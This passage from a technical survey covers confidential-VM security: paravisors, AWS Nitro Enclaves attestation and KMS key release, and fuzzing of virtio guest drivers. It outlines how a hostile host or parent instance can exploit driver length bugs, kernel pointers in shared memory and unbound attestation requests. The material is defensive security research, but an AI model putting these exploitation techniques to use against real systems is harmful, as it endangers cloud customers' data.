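KVM is further behind. Rödel's June 2026 patch series, *KVM Planes + SEV-SNP Support*, contains 60 patches that let KVM run COCONUT-SVSM at VMPL0 and Linux at VMPL2. The patches had several known limitations, and an automated test triggered a kernel warning in the new code. Developers were still discussing the design on 17 July, when Bottomley (2026) argued in *kvm* against a strict ranking of the levels because two layers might need to distrust each other. Distributors had begun packaging the SVSM itself, as Red Hat's *Update coconut-svsm RPM to 2026-01.devel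 release* shows.

### More code to trust

One objection to a paravisor is that it enlarges the trusted computing base. The guest kernel must still be trusted because it handles the workload's data, so the total amount of trusted code grows, although the part exposed to the host is supposed to shrink.

How much a trusted layer shrinks the code exposed to the host depends on its design. Rödel reports in *COCONUT Secure VM Service Module Discussion* that an early version of COCONUT-SVSM had just over 12,000 lines of Rust. Debian counts about 27 million lines of C in its Linux 6.19 source package, though any one guest uses only a small fraction of them. The 12,000 lines did not yet include a TPM, and a disk or network proxy would add more. OpenHCL is larger because it combines Rust programs with its own Linux kernel, so some of the hardening that the guest kernel no longer needs has to happen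 in OpenHCL's kernel instead.

A flaw in this layer is also worse than one in a driver. In a discussion of the SVSM's design, Bottomley called an exploit that can fake attestation reports the "gold standard", because remote verification is then worthless. The critical secret is the key that VMPL0 uses to request its reports, and he wanted it confined to the SVSM's innermost part, with services such as the TPM running at a lower privilege. An attacker who took over only the TPM could still fake any evidence that depends on it. COCONUT-SVSM's developers planned the same split, and Rödel says the project accepts slower performance in return for security.

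Reviews of TDX have found bugs in the supporting features too. Intel and Microsoft reviewed TDX 1.5, focusing on TD partitioning and two other new features. They examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities, three of which broke the core promise of confidentiality and integrity. A separate review by Google notes that partitioning and live migration both enlarge the trusted computing base. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) also describes this review, which found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser problems, by SecurityWeek's count. Intel has fixed all five vulnerabilities, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

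The flaw Google highlighted was in live migration, which moves a running VM to another server. A malicious host could change a setting during the move and turn a protected VM into one it could debug. This flaw is not evidence against partitioning itself, but both reviews weaken the argument that new hardware features can take over the host's jobs without drawbacks, since Intel's own module had to grow to provide them.

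### Who writes the layer

Eisoldt and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that customers who want protection from the provider still have to trust the provider's code inside the guest. They compared the confidential VMs of the major cloud providers and found that every provider keeps control over critical parts of the trusted software, and that some also intervene in attestation. Having to trust the provider can matter legally. In Germany, gematik, which sets requirements for digital health services, demands technical measures that stop infrastructure providers from accessing the cryptographic material behind systems such as electronic patient records.

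Supporters can answer that a paravisor, unlike the host, is measured, so a provider that swapped in a different version would change the launch measurement. But a hash only identifies the code, and a customer who cannot inspect that code learns only that the provider is running the version it intended. OpenHCL's published source and COCONUT-SVSM's shared development are better answers, provided that customers can build the program themselves and obtain the same hash. Even then, the provider must let them check the hardware's report directly or supply their own layer. A guest can avoid this problem by running at VMPL0 without an SVSM, but Asad and colleagues note that a kernel exploit then gives the attacker the highest privilege level.

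### Devices that prove their identity

Trusted devices could take the host out of the data path. In 2023, Kroah-Hartman asked for devices that attest to their identity as processors do, and a PCI standard called TDISP now provides for this. AMD implements it as SEV-TIO (Trusted I/O) and Intel as TDX Connect.

On AMD, the device first authenticates itself to the guest, which checks its identity and firmware and decides whether to admit it. Encryption protects the PCIe link between the device and the processor. Until the guest admits the device, the IOMMU, which controls devices' access to memory, blocks it from private pages. Afterwards, the device can read and write private memory directly, without a bounce buffer. A paravisor can also manage such a device and present it to the guest as a VMBus disk or network card, so an older operating system needs no new driver.

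Asad and colleagues (June 2026) list Trusted I/O among the features of current AMD processors, and Intel introduces TDX Connect with TDX 2.0 for devices including GPUs and other AI accelerators. NVIDIA markets its Blackwell GPUs as compatible with such features. The processor, device and guest must all support trusted I/O, and cloud customers also need a provider that offers the combination. Guests without it still use bounce buffers, as do all purely virtual devices.

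Authentication establishes which firmware a device runs, but not whether that firmware has bugs. Bugs matter more once the device is trusted, because a flawed trusted device can write to private memory, while an untrusted one can reach only shared pages. TLS and disk encryption do not prevent those writes. The argument for trusted devices is that the owner trusts one manufacturer's firmware instead of an entire host, and the firmware's versions are easier to follow than those of a cloud's kernels. This is reasonable for a GPU, which has to work on unencrypted data anyway, but the case is less clear for a network card, since the guest should encrypt its traffic regardless.

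### Narrower interfaces and the cost of copying

Some researchers would rather redesign the interface to the host. In *Towards (Really) Safe and Fast Confidential I/O* (2023), Lefeuvre, Chisnall and colleagues argued that existing interfaces trade security against performance and achieve neither. Adding checks to an interface designed for a trusted host slows it down and is easy to get wrong. They explored interfaces designed from the start for an untrusted host, and suggested isolating the network stack from the application inside the guest, so that a host that compromised the network stack would not automatically control the application.

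Copying data through bounce buffers is part of the performance problem. In *Bifrost* (2023), Li, Mi and colleagues found that this copying and packet processing together could take up more than half of the processor's cycles in network-heavy applications. Their design avoids encrypting data again for private memory when TLS has already encrypted it, and combines packets before the guest receives them. In the best case, a confidential VM with Bifrost outperformed an ordinary VM by 21.5%.

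In *Bridge the Future* (2024), Li, Srivastava and Yan went on to question whether networking needs trusted devices. TDISP encrypts the link to a network card, but the traffic already needs encryption beyond the card. Their software, running on standard SEV-SNP processors, came within 6% of the performance they expected from an ideal trusted device, without adding any device to the trusted computing base. Speed is therefore a weak reason to trust a network card, though the guest still has to handle whatever packets and control messages the host sends.

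## The case for a trusted hypervisor: AWS Nitro Enclaves and the untrusted parent instance

Hardening the guest and adding a trusted layer both defend against a hypervisor that might be hostile. Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead wrote its own small hypervisor, keeps it inside the trusted computing base and asks customers to rely on it. Its Nitro Enclaves feature treats the customer's own rented server as untrusted.

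AWS rents out virtual machines, called instances, through its EC2 service. A Nitro Enclave is a separate virtual machine that uses memory and processor cores taken from one of these instances, called its parent instance. The enclave runs its own kernel but has no disk, no network connection and no login, so everything that enters or leaves it passes through the parent.

AWS's *Confidential computing* explains this design by separating two aims. The first is to protect customers from the cloud operator, which AWS says every Nitro-based instance already does without changes to the customer's code. The second is to let customers split their own workload into more trusted and less trusted parts, which is the purpose of enclaves. An enclave has the same protection from AWS as an ordinary instance, plus protection from the customer's administrators and from anyone who breaks into the parent instance.

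### AWS's case for its hypervisor

AWS moved most of the host software from the main processor to separate hardware. Nitro Cards handle networking, storage and control of the server, and a Nitro Security Chip protects the server's firmware from unauthorized changes. The Nitro Hypervisor still runs on the main processor, but it does little else besides dividing up memory and cores and isolating instances from each other.

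The hypervisor has no networking stack and never starts communication with the rest of the system. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, any attempt to do so would be a clear sign of a flaw or a break-in. The hypervisor also has no shell, SSH or interactive debugger (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). Maintenance staff work through administrative APIs, which log their use and, according to AWS, give no access to customers' data.

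This design removes some of the conditions behind the KVM escapes of 2026. PwnEscape, for example, exploited packet handling in the host kernel, whereas AWS runs its equivalent code on the cards, away from the processors that run customers' workloads. This leaves less code running beside the guest, but the cards are still part of the trusted computing base, so customers still have to trust the code that AWS moved there.

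NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the Nitro System in 2023 and found no gaps in the design that would undermine AWS's claims. AWS claims, among other things, that hosts can run only tested and signed software, which no employee can deploy directly. The review covered the design of the administrative APIs and how AWS builds and manages them. It therefore supports the claim that AWS staff cannot get into the hosts, but provides much less evidence on whether a guest could exploit a bug in the hypervisor.

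### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS's best evidence on that question concerns a newer component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which it announced in December 2025. InfoQ (2026) reported its release in June 2026 with instances based on Graviton5, an Arm processor that AWS designed. Instances on other processors do not have it.

The engine is a small Rust program that sits beneath the Nitro Hypervisor and controls the tables that map each virtual machine's addresses to physical memory (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The rest of the hypervisor can no longer access a guest's memory, registers or devices directly and must use a few narrow calls. CVE-2026-99312 let a KVM guest take control of this kind of table, so the engine protects a part of the hypervisor where real vulnerabilities occur.

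AWS engineers verified the engine with Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved that the code meets its specification and is free of memory errors and crashes. They also proved confidentiality, meaning that an observer cannot distinguish two system states that differ only in a guest's private data, except through information the guest is allowed to release. They proved integrity as well, meaning that operations on one virtual machine do not change the private state of any other. The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 in 2026.

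Nitro has been formally verified only in part, although Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls it the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who did the verification, report that it covers the core calls for managing virtual machines, guest power management, various utility calls and some of the handling of memory faults. It does not yet cover PCI device management or the virtual interrupt controller. This gap is significant because devices and interrupts are two of the main ways a hypervisor influences a guest.

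The proofs also assume that the hardware and the Rust compiler work correctly. The rest of the Nitro Hypervisor has no such proof, although this matters less if the engine confines it as intended. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, so they could judge whether the specification captures what customers care about.

### Taking Amazon's word for it

The main objection is that customers cannot check any of this. The security firm Trail of Bits raised it in February 2024 in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, the first of three posts. AWS owns both the key that signs attestation documents and the infrastructure they describe, so attestation would offer no protection if AWS were malicious or compromised. Trail of Bits contrasted this with Intel's SGX, where Intel holds the attestation key and a separate company runs the server. SEV-SNP divides trust in the same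 way, because a cloud provider would need a key from AMD to forge a report.

An enclave's attestation document contains no measurement of the Nitro Hypervisor either. Including a hash of the hypervisor would add little, since the hypervisor signs the document and a malicious one could insert whatever value the customer expected.

AWS does not really dispute the point. Wilson's slides state that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust", and present the reviews, the white papers and the proofs as reasons to grant it. AWS has also written its restrictions on operator access into its service terms, which give customers a legal remedy for a breach but do not help them detect one.

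AMD's customers also have to trust a company, both for the chip and for the PSP's firmware. Splitting trust between AMD and the cloud provider helps only as long as the chip is secure, because a hostile host that finds a flaw in SEV-SNP doesn't need AMD's cooperation. The split still matters to a customer whose main concern is the cloud provider. A customer that worries mostly about its own administrators or malware on its servers gives up much less by trusting AWS.

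### How an enclave starts

The parent instance starts the enclave, much as an untrusted host starts a confidential VM:

1. The parent gives up resources. An administrator reserves whole processor cores and a fixed amount of memory, and the parent's kernel releases them as if someone had unplugged the hardware. The first core always stays with the parent.
2. The parent copies the enclave image file into the reserved memory. This file contains a Linux kernel, its command line, a small startup filesystem and a second filesystem that the build tool creates from the customer's Docker image.
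3. The parent asks the Nitro Hypervisor to start the enclave. The hypervisor reads the file, records hashes of its contents and boots the kernel. The parent can no longer reach the enclave's memory or cores.
4. The enclave sends the parent a short "heartbeat" signal to show that it is running.
5. When the enclave needs to prove its identity, it asks the hypervisor for an attestation document. This contains the hashes, a timestamp and any data the enclave wants to include, such as a random number from the verifier or a public key. The signature traces back to an AWS root certificate.

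A hostile parent can change the image before step 3, but the hashes will then differ from those the customer recorded when building it.

AWS supplies some of the contents of an enclave image ready-made, including the startup program and the driver that requests attestation documents. In 2024 Trail of Bits compared three copies of each, one from an EC2 instance, one from AWS's code repository and one it compiled from AWS's published source. No two copies of either matched. Customers therefore could not easily confirm that the ready-made programs came from the published source, though the mismatches need not mean tampering.

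The hypervisor's code for reading image files is closed source, so Trail of Bits had to study it by modifying files and trying to boot them. AWS's public tool for inspecting images parsed some files differently from the hypervisor, so it could report different hashes from the ones the hypervisor would sign. Trail of Bits advised against using the tool on images from untrusted sources.

### What each PCR covers

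AWS stores the hashes in platform configuration registers (PCRs), a term it borrows from TPM chips. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six.

| Register | What it covers | When the customer can calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | The whole image: kernel, command line and all filesystems | When building the image |
| PCR1 | The kernel, its command line and the startup filesystem | When building the image |
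| PCR2 | The customer's application | When building the image |
| PCR3 | The parent's IAM role, which sets its permissions in AWS | Once the role exists |
| PCR4 | The parent's instance ID | After launching the parent |
| PCR8 | The certificate that signed the image | When building a signed image |

PCR3 and PCR4 identify the parent but not the software on it. An attacker who takes over the parent keeps the same role and instance ID, so both values still match. They do help when someone copies a genuine image and runs it on an instance they control. The enclave would behave correctly there, but the attacker could study it more freely through side channels.

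A key server can require a specific PCR0 value, which ties a key to one exact image, or a specific PCR8 value, which allows any image signed with a given certificate. AWS recommends combining PCR3 with PCR8 because the rule still works after the image is updated. Trail of Bits prefers PCR0 but accepts PCR8 if the owner can protect the signing key. With PCR8 alone, an old signed image with a known bug still passes the check, and the parent instance controls which image starts.

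PCR0 has a small flaw because the hypervisor joins the parts of the image before hashing them and doesn't mark where one ends and the next begins. Someone could move bytes from the start of the application's filesystem to the end of the startup filesystem without changing PCR0. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this, but suggested also checking PCR1 and PCR2, which would change.

An enclave in debug mode, which lets the parent read its console, reports all-zero PCRs. A verifier that expects real values will reject it.

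### What the parent controls

An enclave communicates over vsock, a type of connection between virtual machines on the same server. Vsock works like a network socket but uses a number, the context ID, in place of an IP address. The parent's context ID is always 3. AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts* describes vsock as the only channel through which an enclave can reach outside services.

This leaves the enclave's kernel far less exposed than that of a confidential VM. The trusted hypervisor manages both ends of the vsock device, so a hostile parent can choose the contents of a message but cannot pose as a faulty disk or network card. Most of the remaining attack surface is the application's own code for reading messages. For example, Trail of Bits warned that a program can loop forever if it keeps waiting for more data after the other side has closed the connection.

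The parent still has a great deal of power over what the enclave experiences:

- It decides when the enclave starts and stops, how many cores and how much memory it gets, and which image it runs.
- It supplies every input, and can withhold, delay, reorder or repeat messages.
- It runs the proxy through which the enclave reaches the internet, and usually supplies the credentials that the enclave uses with other AWS services.
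- It provides all lasting storage. The enclave loses its data when it stops, and AWS offers no built-in way to seal data for the next run.

Encryption and authentication protect the content of messages and files, but they don't stop the parent from resending an old message that is still valid. The application has to detect these replays itself, for example by numbering its messages. The parent can also return last week's encrypted file in place of today's, a weakness that confidential VMs share.

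Denial of service by the parent is out of scope, as it is for confidential VMs, but Trail of Bits considered denial of service a real risk when outside users can cause it. For example, if an enclave handles one connection at a time, a single user can block everyone else.

### A key request to AWS KMS

Most enclaves start without any secrets and have to fetch them. A tutorial by AWS shows how this works for a language model. The owner encrypts the weights of MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, with a data key. The owner then encrypts the data key with a master key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which never releases master keys. Both encrypted items can sit in ordinary storage. To load the model, the enclave needs KMS to decrypt the data key:

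1. The enclave creates a key pair and asks the hypervisor for an attestation document that includes the public key.
2. It sends KMS a decryption request with the encrypted data key and the attestation document. The request travels over vsock to the proxy on the parent, which forwards it.
3. KMS checks the document's signature, makes sure that it is at most five minutes old and compares its PCRs with the master key's policy.
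4. KMS decrypts the data key and immediately encrypts it again with the enclave's public key. Where a normal request would return the data key itself, AWS returns only this encrypted copy.
5. The enclave decrypts the copy with its private key and uses the data key to decrypt the weights in its own memory.

The parent relays every byte of this exchange but never obtains the data key, because the private key stays inside the enclave. Nor can it get the data key by asking KMS directly, as long as the policy demands a matching attestation document. (The tutorial runs its enclave in debug mode so that readers can watch the logs. A real deployment has to turn this off, since a policy based on PCRs is of no use when they are all zero.)

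Encrypting the response keeps it secret, but doesn't prove that it answers the request the enclave sent. In an analysis of this channel published in August 2026, Trail of Bits found that the attestation document is not bound to the rest of the request, and that KMS ignores the fields in which the enclave could put a random number. These gaps and the parent's control of storage make several attacks possible.

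| What a hostile parent can do | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Swap one encrypted data key or file for another | They are stored outside the enclave, and one master key may protect many of them | Attach a label (encryption context) that the enclave chooses and KMS checks |
| Make the enclave use the wrong master key | Nothing authenticates the key identifier stored with the encrypted data | Put the full identifier in the measured image, and compare it with the response |
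| Reuse an attestation document in requests of its own | The document stays valid for five minutes and fits any supported operation | Open the TLS connection inside the enclave, so that the parent never sees the document |
| Replace the response from KMS | Anyone who knows the public key can encrypt to it | Use TLS as above, with Amazon's certificate authority in the measured image |
| Learn from the timing, order and size of messages | The parent carries the traffic | Take this into account when designing the protocol |

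If the parent instance reuses an attestation document to make its own requests to KMS, it cannot read the responses, because KMS encrypts them for the enclave. It could still pass them to the enclave later and confuse a program that expects a different response. Swapping responses is more dangerous if the attacker also has permission to encrypt under the master key, because the attacker can then choose the data the enclave receives. In AWS's example, the enclave would load a model supplied by the attacker. Trail of Bits recommended withdrawing the encryption permission once setup is complete.

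TLS must therefore begin inside the enclave to protect against a parent that alters traffic. According to AWS's documentation, sessions with KMS run between KMS and the enclave and are protected from the parent. But Trail of Bits found that AWS's own C library for these sessions contains vulnerabilities that let the parent exploit the enclave, and advised developers to use other libraries. This is a serious weakness because enclaves are designed to keep the parent out.

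Even with a sound channel, security depends on the key's policy. Trail of Bits gave an example of a policy that seems to reserve a key for one enclave but also grants the account's root identity full access. In AWS, such a grant lets any role in the account use the key without attestation if the role's own permissions allow it.

This matters most when the enclave serves people outside the company that owns the AWS account. They can verify the enclave's code, but an insider at the company might ask KMS for the same keys. The enclave could check the key policy before using a key, but the insider could change the policy afterwards. The owner can block all policy changes, but this makes updates difficult, and AWS's support staff can still restore access. Trail of Bits knew of no public log that would let outsiders notice a policy change. It also thought KMS probably encrypts its responses outside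 its secure hardware modules, in which case AWS insiders could in theory tamper with them.

### Clock, random numbers and shared caches

Trusting the hypervisor solves the problems of where to get the time and random numbers, which are much harder for SEV-SNP and TDX guests. Trail of Bits examined both problems in September 2024.

An attacker who could set an enclave's clock back could make it accept an expired TLS certificate. The parent instance cannot do this, because the enclave gets the date from the hypervisor through kvm-clock. The processor's cycle counter measures elapsed time but does not give the date. When Trail of Bits turned kvm-clock off, the enclave's clock showed 30 November 1999. Trail of Bits advised developers to check in the application that kvm-clock is active, in case something goes wrong during startup. It also advised against using the timestamp in attestation documents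 as a clock, since the hypervisor generates it separately and it may differ from the enclave's time.

The Linux kernel generates random numbers by mixing several sources, including the processor's generator and one that the Nitro platform provides. Trail of Bits again recommended confirming that the kernel is using the Nitro source, and running a kernel newer than 5.17.12 because of improvements to Linux's random number generation. In 2024 it also suggested fetching extra randomness from KMS. By 2026 it was neutral on this, since enclaves already have a good source and the additional code might do more harm than good.

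Protection against side channels is less settled. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that an enclave never shares a core with its parent, so the two never share the small, fast caches within a core. Most known side-channel attacks have relied on sharing a core. But a group of cores shares the larger L3 cache, and Trail of Bits concluded that in the worst case an enclave shares it with its parent or with other enclaves. One program can sometimes infer what another is doing from how they compete for such a cache, and researchers have shown that this is feasible in public clouds.

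The enclave can avoid this by occupying a full group of cores, but the parent then needs more than one group, which is expensive. Trail of Bits pointed out that users could not tell whether this arrangement was in place unless the attestation document included it. The cheaper defence is to write cryptographic code whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. Such code is advisable in any case, because the parent can time the enclave's responses very precisely, without variable network delays.

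### GPUs and attestation of whole instances

A more basic limitation for AI is that enclaves cannot use GPUs. AWS's tutorial runs a model with 4 billion parameters on CPUs, but CPUs would be far too slow for the largest models. AWS (2024) acknowledged in April that enclaves worked only on the CPU and announced plans to extend the same encrypted workflow to GPUs and other AI chips.

AWS eventually released a different product. William Yap, an AWS product manager, explained why in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Customers wanted GPUs, networking and storage, and adding all of these to an enclave would have made it increasingly like an ordinary instance. AWS therefore added attestation to ordinary instances and launched it in September 2025 as EC2 instance attestation (AWS, 2025).

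The owner first builds an Attestable AMI, a machine image with a corresponding hash of its applications, code and boot process. When an instance starts from that image, a virtual TPM called NitroTPM measures what boots. The instance can then obtain a signed attestation document and present it to KMS, which releases keys as it does for an enclave. The hash covers only the state at boot, so AWS's *Attestable AMIs* recommends a read-only root filesystem whose contents the kernel verifies as it reads them.

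This arrangement has no parent instance, so there is no hostile proxy between the instance and KMS. But an enclave has no login or network connection by design, whereas an instance lacks them only if its owner builds the image that way. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises owners to remove all interactive access, include only trusted software, set up a firewall inside the instance, make storage read-only and accept only authenticated, logged API calls. Attestation works equally well for an image that was built without following this advice, so an outside party who wants to know that nobody can log in has to examine the image as well as its hash.

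The instance also has a larger attack surface than an enclave, since it runs its own network services and storage drivers along with the GPU's software. The owner of an attested EC2 instance must also trust AWS more, because they rely on it to have attached a genuine GPU and kept other customers away from it. The Nitro Hypervisor connects the GPU to the instance, and AWS considers the GPU to be inside the instance's protected boundary. With SEV-TIO or TDX Connect, the guest checks the device's identity itself.

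## Can guest drivers withstand a malicious device?

Guest hardening relies on the guest kernel's drivers to safely handle whatever a hostile host sends. A trusted layer or a trusted hypervisor takes over part of that job, but adds code that the owner must trust. Which approach is better depends partly on how sound the drivers are, which researchers have tested mainly by fuzzing since 2021. They found dozens of bugs in unhardened drivers, including some that let the host run its own code inside the guest. Intel audited and fuzzed the few drivers that its guest kernel permits, but one of them, the virtio network driver, still needed a fix for an out-of-bounds write in June 2026.

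### How a virtio queue works

A virtio device is host software, such as part of QEMU. It exchanges data with the guest's driver through a queue in shared memory. In the layout that Rodionov and Deacon (2022), in *Fuzzing Host-to-Guest Attack Surface in Android Protected KVM*, describe, the queue has three parts:

- The descriptor table describes buffers. Each entry holds a buffer's address, its length, some flags and the number of the next entry, in case several buffers belong together. One of the flags marks buffers that the device may write to.
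- The available ring lists the entries that the driver is offering to the device.
- The used ring lists the entries that the device has finished with. For each one, the device adds the number of bytes it wrote.

An incoming network packet passes through the queue like this:

1. The driver sets aside a private buffer for the packet. The device cannot write there, so the kernel's swiotlb code reserves a matching slot in the bounce buffer, and the driver puts the address of that slot in a descriptor.
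2. The driver adds the descriptor to the available ring.
3. The device copies a packet into the slot, enters the descriptor and the packet's length in the used ring, and interrupts the guest.
4. The swiotlb code copies the data from the slot to the private buffer, and the driver hands the packet to the network stack.

A well-behaved device writes only to the buffers and the used ring. But the whole queue is in shared memory, so a hostile host can also change the descriptors, including the addresses and lengths the driver wrote.

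### Reporting 65,000 bytes for a 1,500-byte buffer

Suppose the driver offers a 1,500-byte buffer, enough for the contents of one standard Ethernet packet. A hostile host can replace that length with 65,000 in two places.

A malicious device can change the length in the descriptor. Until 2021, Linux used that field to decide how much to copy in step 4. If the device set the length to 65,000, the swiotlb code would copy 65,000 bytes into a 1,500-byte buffer, and the extra 63,500 bytes would overwrite whatever came next in private memory. The attacker would also control the contents of those bytes, because they came from shared memory.

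A malicious device can also report in the used ring that it wrote 65,000 bytes to a 1,500-byte buffer. A driver that accepts this number will treat the memory after the buffer as part of the packet. It may then read other private data as if it had arrived over the network, or write past the end of another structure that it sizes by the packet.

In both cases, the guest can keep a record in private memory of the 1,500-byte limit it chose and reject any larger length. The virtio network driver gained a check on the used length in 2021, and Intruder's *CVE-2021-47352* (2024) rates the missing check 7.8 out of 10 for severity. Such a check can't catch a false length below the limit. If the device reports 900 bytes for a 1,400-byte packet, the driver will accept a truncated packet, and the guest has to rely on TLS to detect the truncation.

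### Double fetches and kernel pointers

Checking a value helps only if the value cannot change afterwards. If a driver reads a length from shared memory, checks it and then reads it again to use it, the host can replace it with a larger one between the two reads. This is called a double fetch. To prevent it, the driver has to copy the value into private memory once, then check and use only the copy.

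The bounce buffer makes that copy automatically for packets and disk blocks, which slides from KVM Forum (2024) list as a benefit of swiotlb. The descriptors and rings are not copied this way. They stay in shared memory because guest and host both use them continuously, so each driver has to read them carefully. Lefeuvre and colleagues, who argued for redesigning these interfaces, also point out a drawback of swiotlb, which is that it copies data even where a double fetch is impossible.

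Some drivers also put kernel pointers in shared memory. When a device returns a buffer, the driver has to find its own record of that buffer, and it is convenient to store the record's address beside the descriptor. This did no harm when the hypervisor could already read all of the guest's memory. In a confidential VM, the host can use the pointer to learn where the kernel keeps its data, a location that Linux randomizes at boot to make attacks harder. The host can also overwrite the pointer to make the driver use a forged record. The driver can avoid both problems by keeping pointers in private memory and sharing only what the device needs.

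### VIA

Hetzelt, Radev and colleagues (2021), in *VIA*, built a fuzzer to find out how common such mistakes were, which nobody knew at the time. Earlier fuzzers for device drivers either needed special hardware or ran a complete virtual machine for each test, which was slow. Those that didn't need a particular device could not test shared memory.

VIA instead compiles the Linux kernel as a library and runs it in an ordinary process, together with the driver and the fuzzing engine. Whenever the driver reads a device register, an I/O port or shared memory, VIA supplies bytes from the fuzzer and records which parts of the driver run. For memory that real hardware could change at any moment, VIA supplies a new value at every read, so it can also expose double fetches. It also removes the pauses that drivers make for slow hardware, and sends an interrupt when the driver is waiting for one.

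These changes let VIA run an average of 570 tests per second. On the 11 drivers that both tools could handle, it ran on average about 2,700 times as many tests per second as Agamotto, an earlier fuzzer based on virtual machines, and covered 2.26 times as much of the drivers' code.

Between November 2020 and February 2021, Hetzelt and colleagues tested 22 drivers from Linux 5.10-rc6. Nineteen were for devices that QEMU emulates and three for devices in Google's confidential VMs. They found 50 new bugs in 20 of the drivers.

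| Bug class | Bugs | What goes wrong | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access | 14 | The driver uses a length or index from the device without checking it | High |
| Invalid memory access | 10 | The same missing checks send the driver to an unusable address | Low |
| Slab management | 8 | The driver uses memory it has already freed, or frees it twice | High |
| Device-shared pointer | 5 | A kernel pointer sits in shared memory | High |
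| Unbounded allocation | 5 | The kernel runs out of memory | Low |
| Assertion failure | 4 | The kernel detects an unexpected state and stops | Low |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | Missing synchronization, division by zero, limited directory traversal | Low |
| Deadlock | 1 | A kernel thread waits forever | Low |

Twenty-seven of the bugs are in the high-severity classes, which means they could leak or corrupt the guest's memory, alone or combined with another bug. The other 23 mostly let the host crash or stall the guest, which it can do anyway. In their conference slides, Hetzelt and colleagues describe 23 of the bugs as probably not exploitable.

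Most of the bugs were easy to reach. Hetzelt and colleagues timed the search in 19 drivers. In 14 of them, the fuzzer found the first bug within a minute on average, including in the virtio network driver after about five seconds. The researchers had, however, removed checksum comparisons from three drivers so that random input could get further.

Intel's list of permitted drivers would have blocked most of the affected code. In VIA's results, though, 15 of the 50 bugs, six of them high severity, were in code the list permits: virtio's shared queue code and the network, disk and console drivers. The list also didn't help Google's customers at the time, because Google's confidential VMs used none of the devices on it. The three drivers those VMs did use had nine bugs in total, six of them high severity.

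### Three attacks on an SEV-ES guest

Hetzelt and colleagues then exploited three of the bugs on a guest protected by SEV-ES, the predecessor of SEV-SNP. The guest ran Linux 5.10.8, and the attacker controlled only its QEMU process.

- **vmxnet3.** This driver, for a network card originally designed by VMware, kept a pointer to each packet's record in shared memory. The record in turn contained the address of a function that the kernel calls when it discards the packet. By substituting a forged record, the host could make the guest kernel run code of its choosing. The fix moved the driver's records out of the memory that the device can access.
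- **virtio_net.** When the device reported an impossibly small maximum packet size, the virtio network driver correctly refused to start and freed its memory. But it forgot to return an error code, so the kernel treated the device as working and used the freed memory when the host later removed the device. This too gave the host code execution. The fix was to return the right error code.
- **swiotlb.** The copy out of the bounce buffer took its length from the descriptor, as in the example above, so the host could overwrite private memory. Every virtio driver in Linux was affected because they share this code. One patch made swiotlb check the size of each copy, and others had virtio keep its own private record of what it had put in the descriptors.

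Memory encryption cannot stop these attacks because the guest carries out every harmful step itself, with its own key. The launch measurement would not reveal them either, because the PSP completes it before any driver runs. Hetzelt and colleagues therefore expected the attacks to also apply to SEV-SNP and TDX, though they could not test this on the processors then available.

The demonstration's main weakness is that address randomization was off. With it on, the attacker would first have to find the kernel's code in memory. VIA had found five bugs that put kernel pointers in shared memory, and any one of them could reveal its location. The attacker also needed some luck with how the guest laid out its memory, but the host, unlike an ordinary attacker, could watch which encrypted pages changed and detach and reattach devices until the layout was right.

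Hetzelt and colleagues reported the bugs to AMD, Intel, Google and the kernel's maintainers. They were advised to publish, because the kernel's threat model did not yet include malicious virtual devices. By the time the paper appeared, fixes existed or were under way for nine of the 50 bugs.

### A length check that did not last

Jason Wang of Red Hat did much of the repair work on virtio. In April 2021, *Untrusted device support for virtio* (Wang, 2021) proposed a first set of patches for guests that do not trust their devices. Wang sent copies to Hetzelt and Radev. A second set, *More virtio hardening* (Wang, 2021), followed in September. It checked the number of queues that a disk reports, the number of ports that a console reports and the used length, and it guarded against unexpected interrupts.

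That last check belonged to the queue code that all virtio drivers share. The code would record how much space the driver had offered for each buffer and reject any larger length the device reported. This would have protected every driver, including those whose developers had never thought about hostile devices.

The kernel's developers merged the length check and then removed it because some older devices report wrong lengths without any bad intent, and the check stopped them from working. In May 2023 Wang, in *virtio_ring*, proposed a new version that exempted older devices and was off by default even for newer ones. Tsirkin refused to merge it without more data on which devices were broken and which worked well. He also asked what had happened to a related patch for interrupts and suggested removing it if nobody could fix it. Wang replied that nobody could list everything a malicious device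 might do, since "auditing and fuzzing won't cover every case", and that a check would solve the problem without such a list.

Lefeuvre and colleagues classified all the hardening changes made to Linux's virtio drivers up to 2023. Of the more than 40 changes, 12 reverted or amended earlier hardening, and some of the reverted changes were never restored. For netvsc, the network driver for Microsoft's Hyper-V, the share of such corrections was half as high, at 14%. The researchers attribute much of the trouble to virtio having to remain compatible with old devices and support both software and hardware ones. Virtio also has two queue formats, and each needs its own hardening.

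### The network driver in 2025 and 2026

As long as the shared code does not check the used length, each driver has to do so itself. The virtio network driver can receive packets in several ways, depending on its settings, and each way needs its own limit. Four corrections to these limits became public within a year:

- In July 2025 came a fix for code that joins several buffers into one packet. It had never compared the received length with the space available, so it could read out of bounds, as OSV's *CVE-2025-38375* (2025) records.
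- The same day brought a correction to another receive path. Its limit included the length of a header that the number under test did not include, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-38413* (2025).
- In December 2025 the problem was a check that had once been right. Developers had since changed how the driver sizes its buffers for large packets but had not updated the limit. An excessive length could make the kernel follow a null pointer, which normally causes a crash (OSV's *CVE-2025-40292* (2025)).
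- In June 2026 that repaired check turned out to be wrong too. Mei (2026), in *virtio-net*, showed that it allowed 20 bytes too many, because the first page of the buffer starts with a padded header. A malicious device could report a length within that gap and make the driver write past the end of an array.

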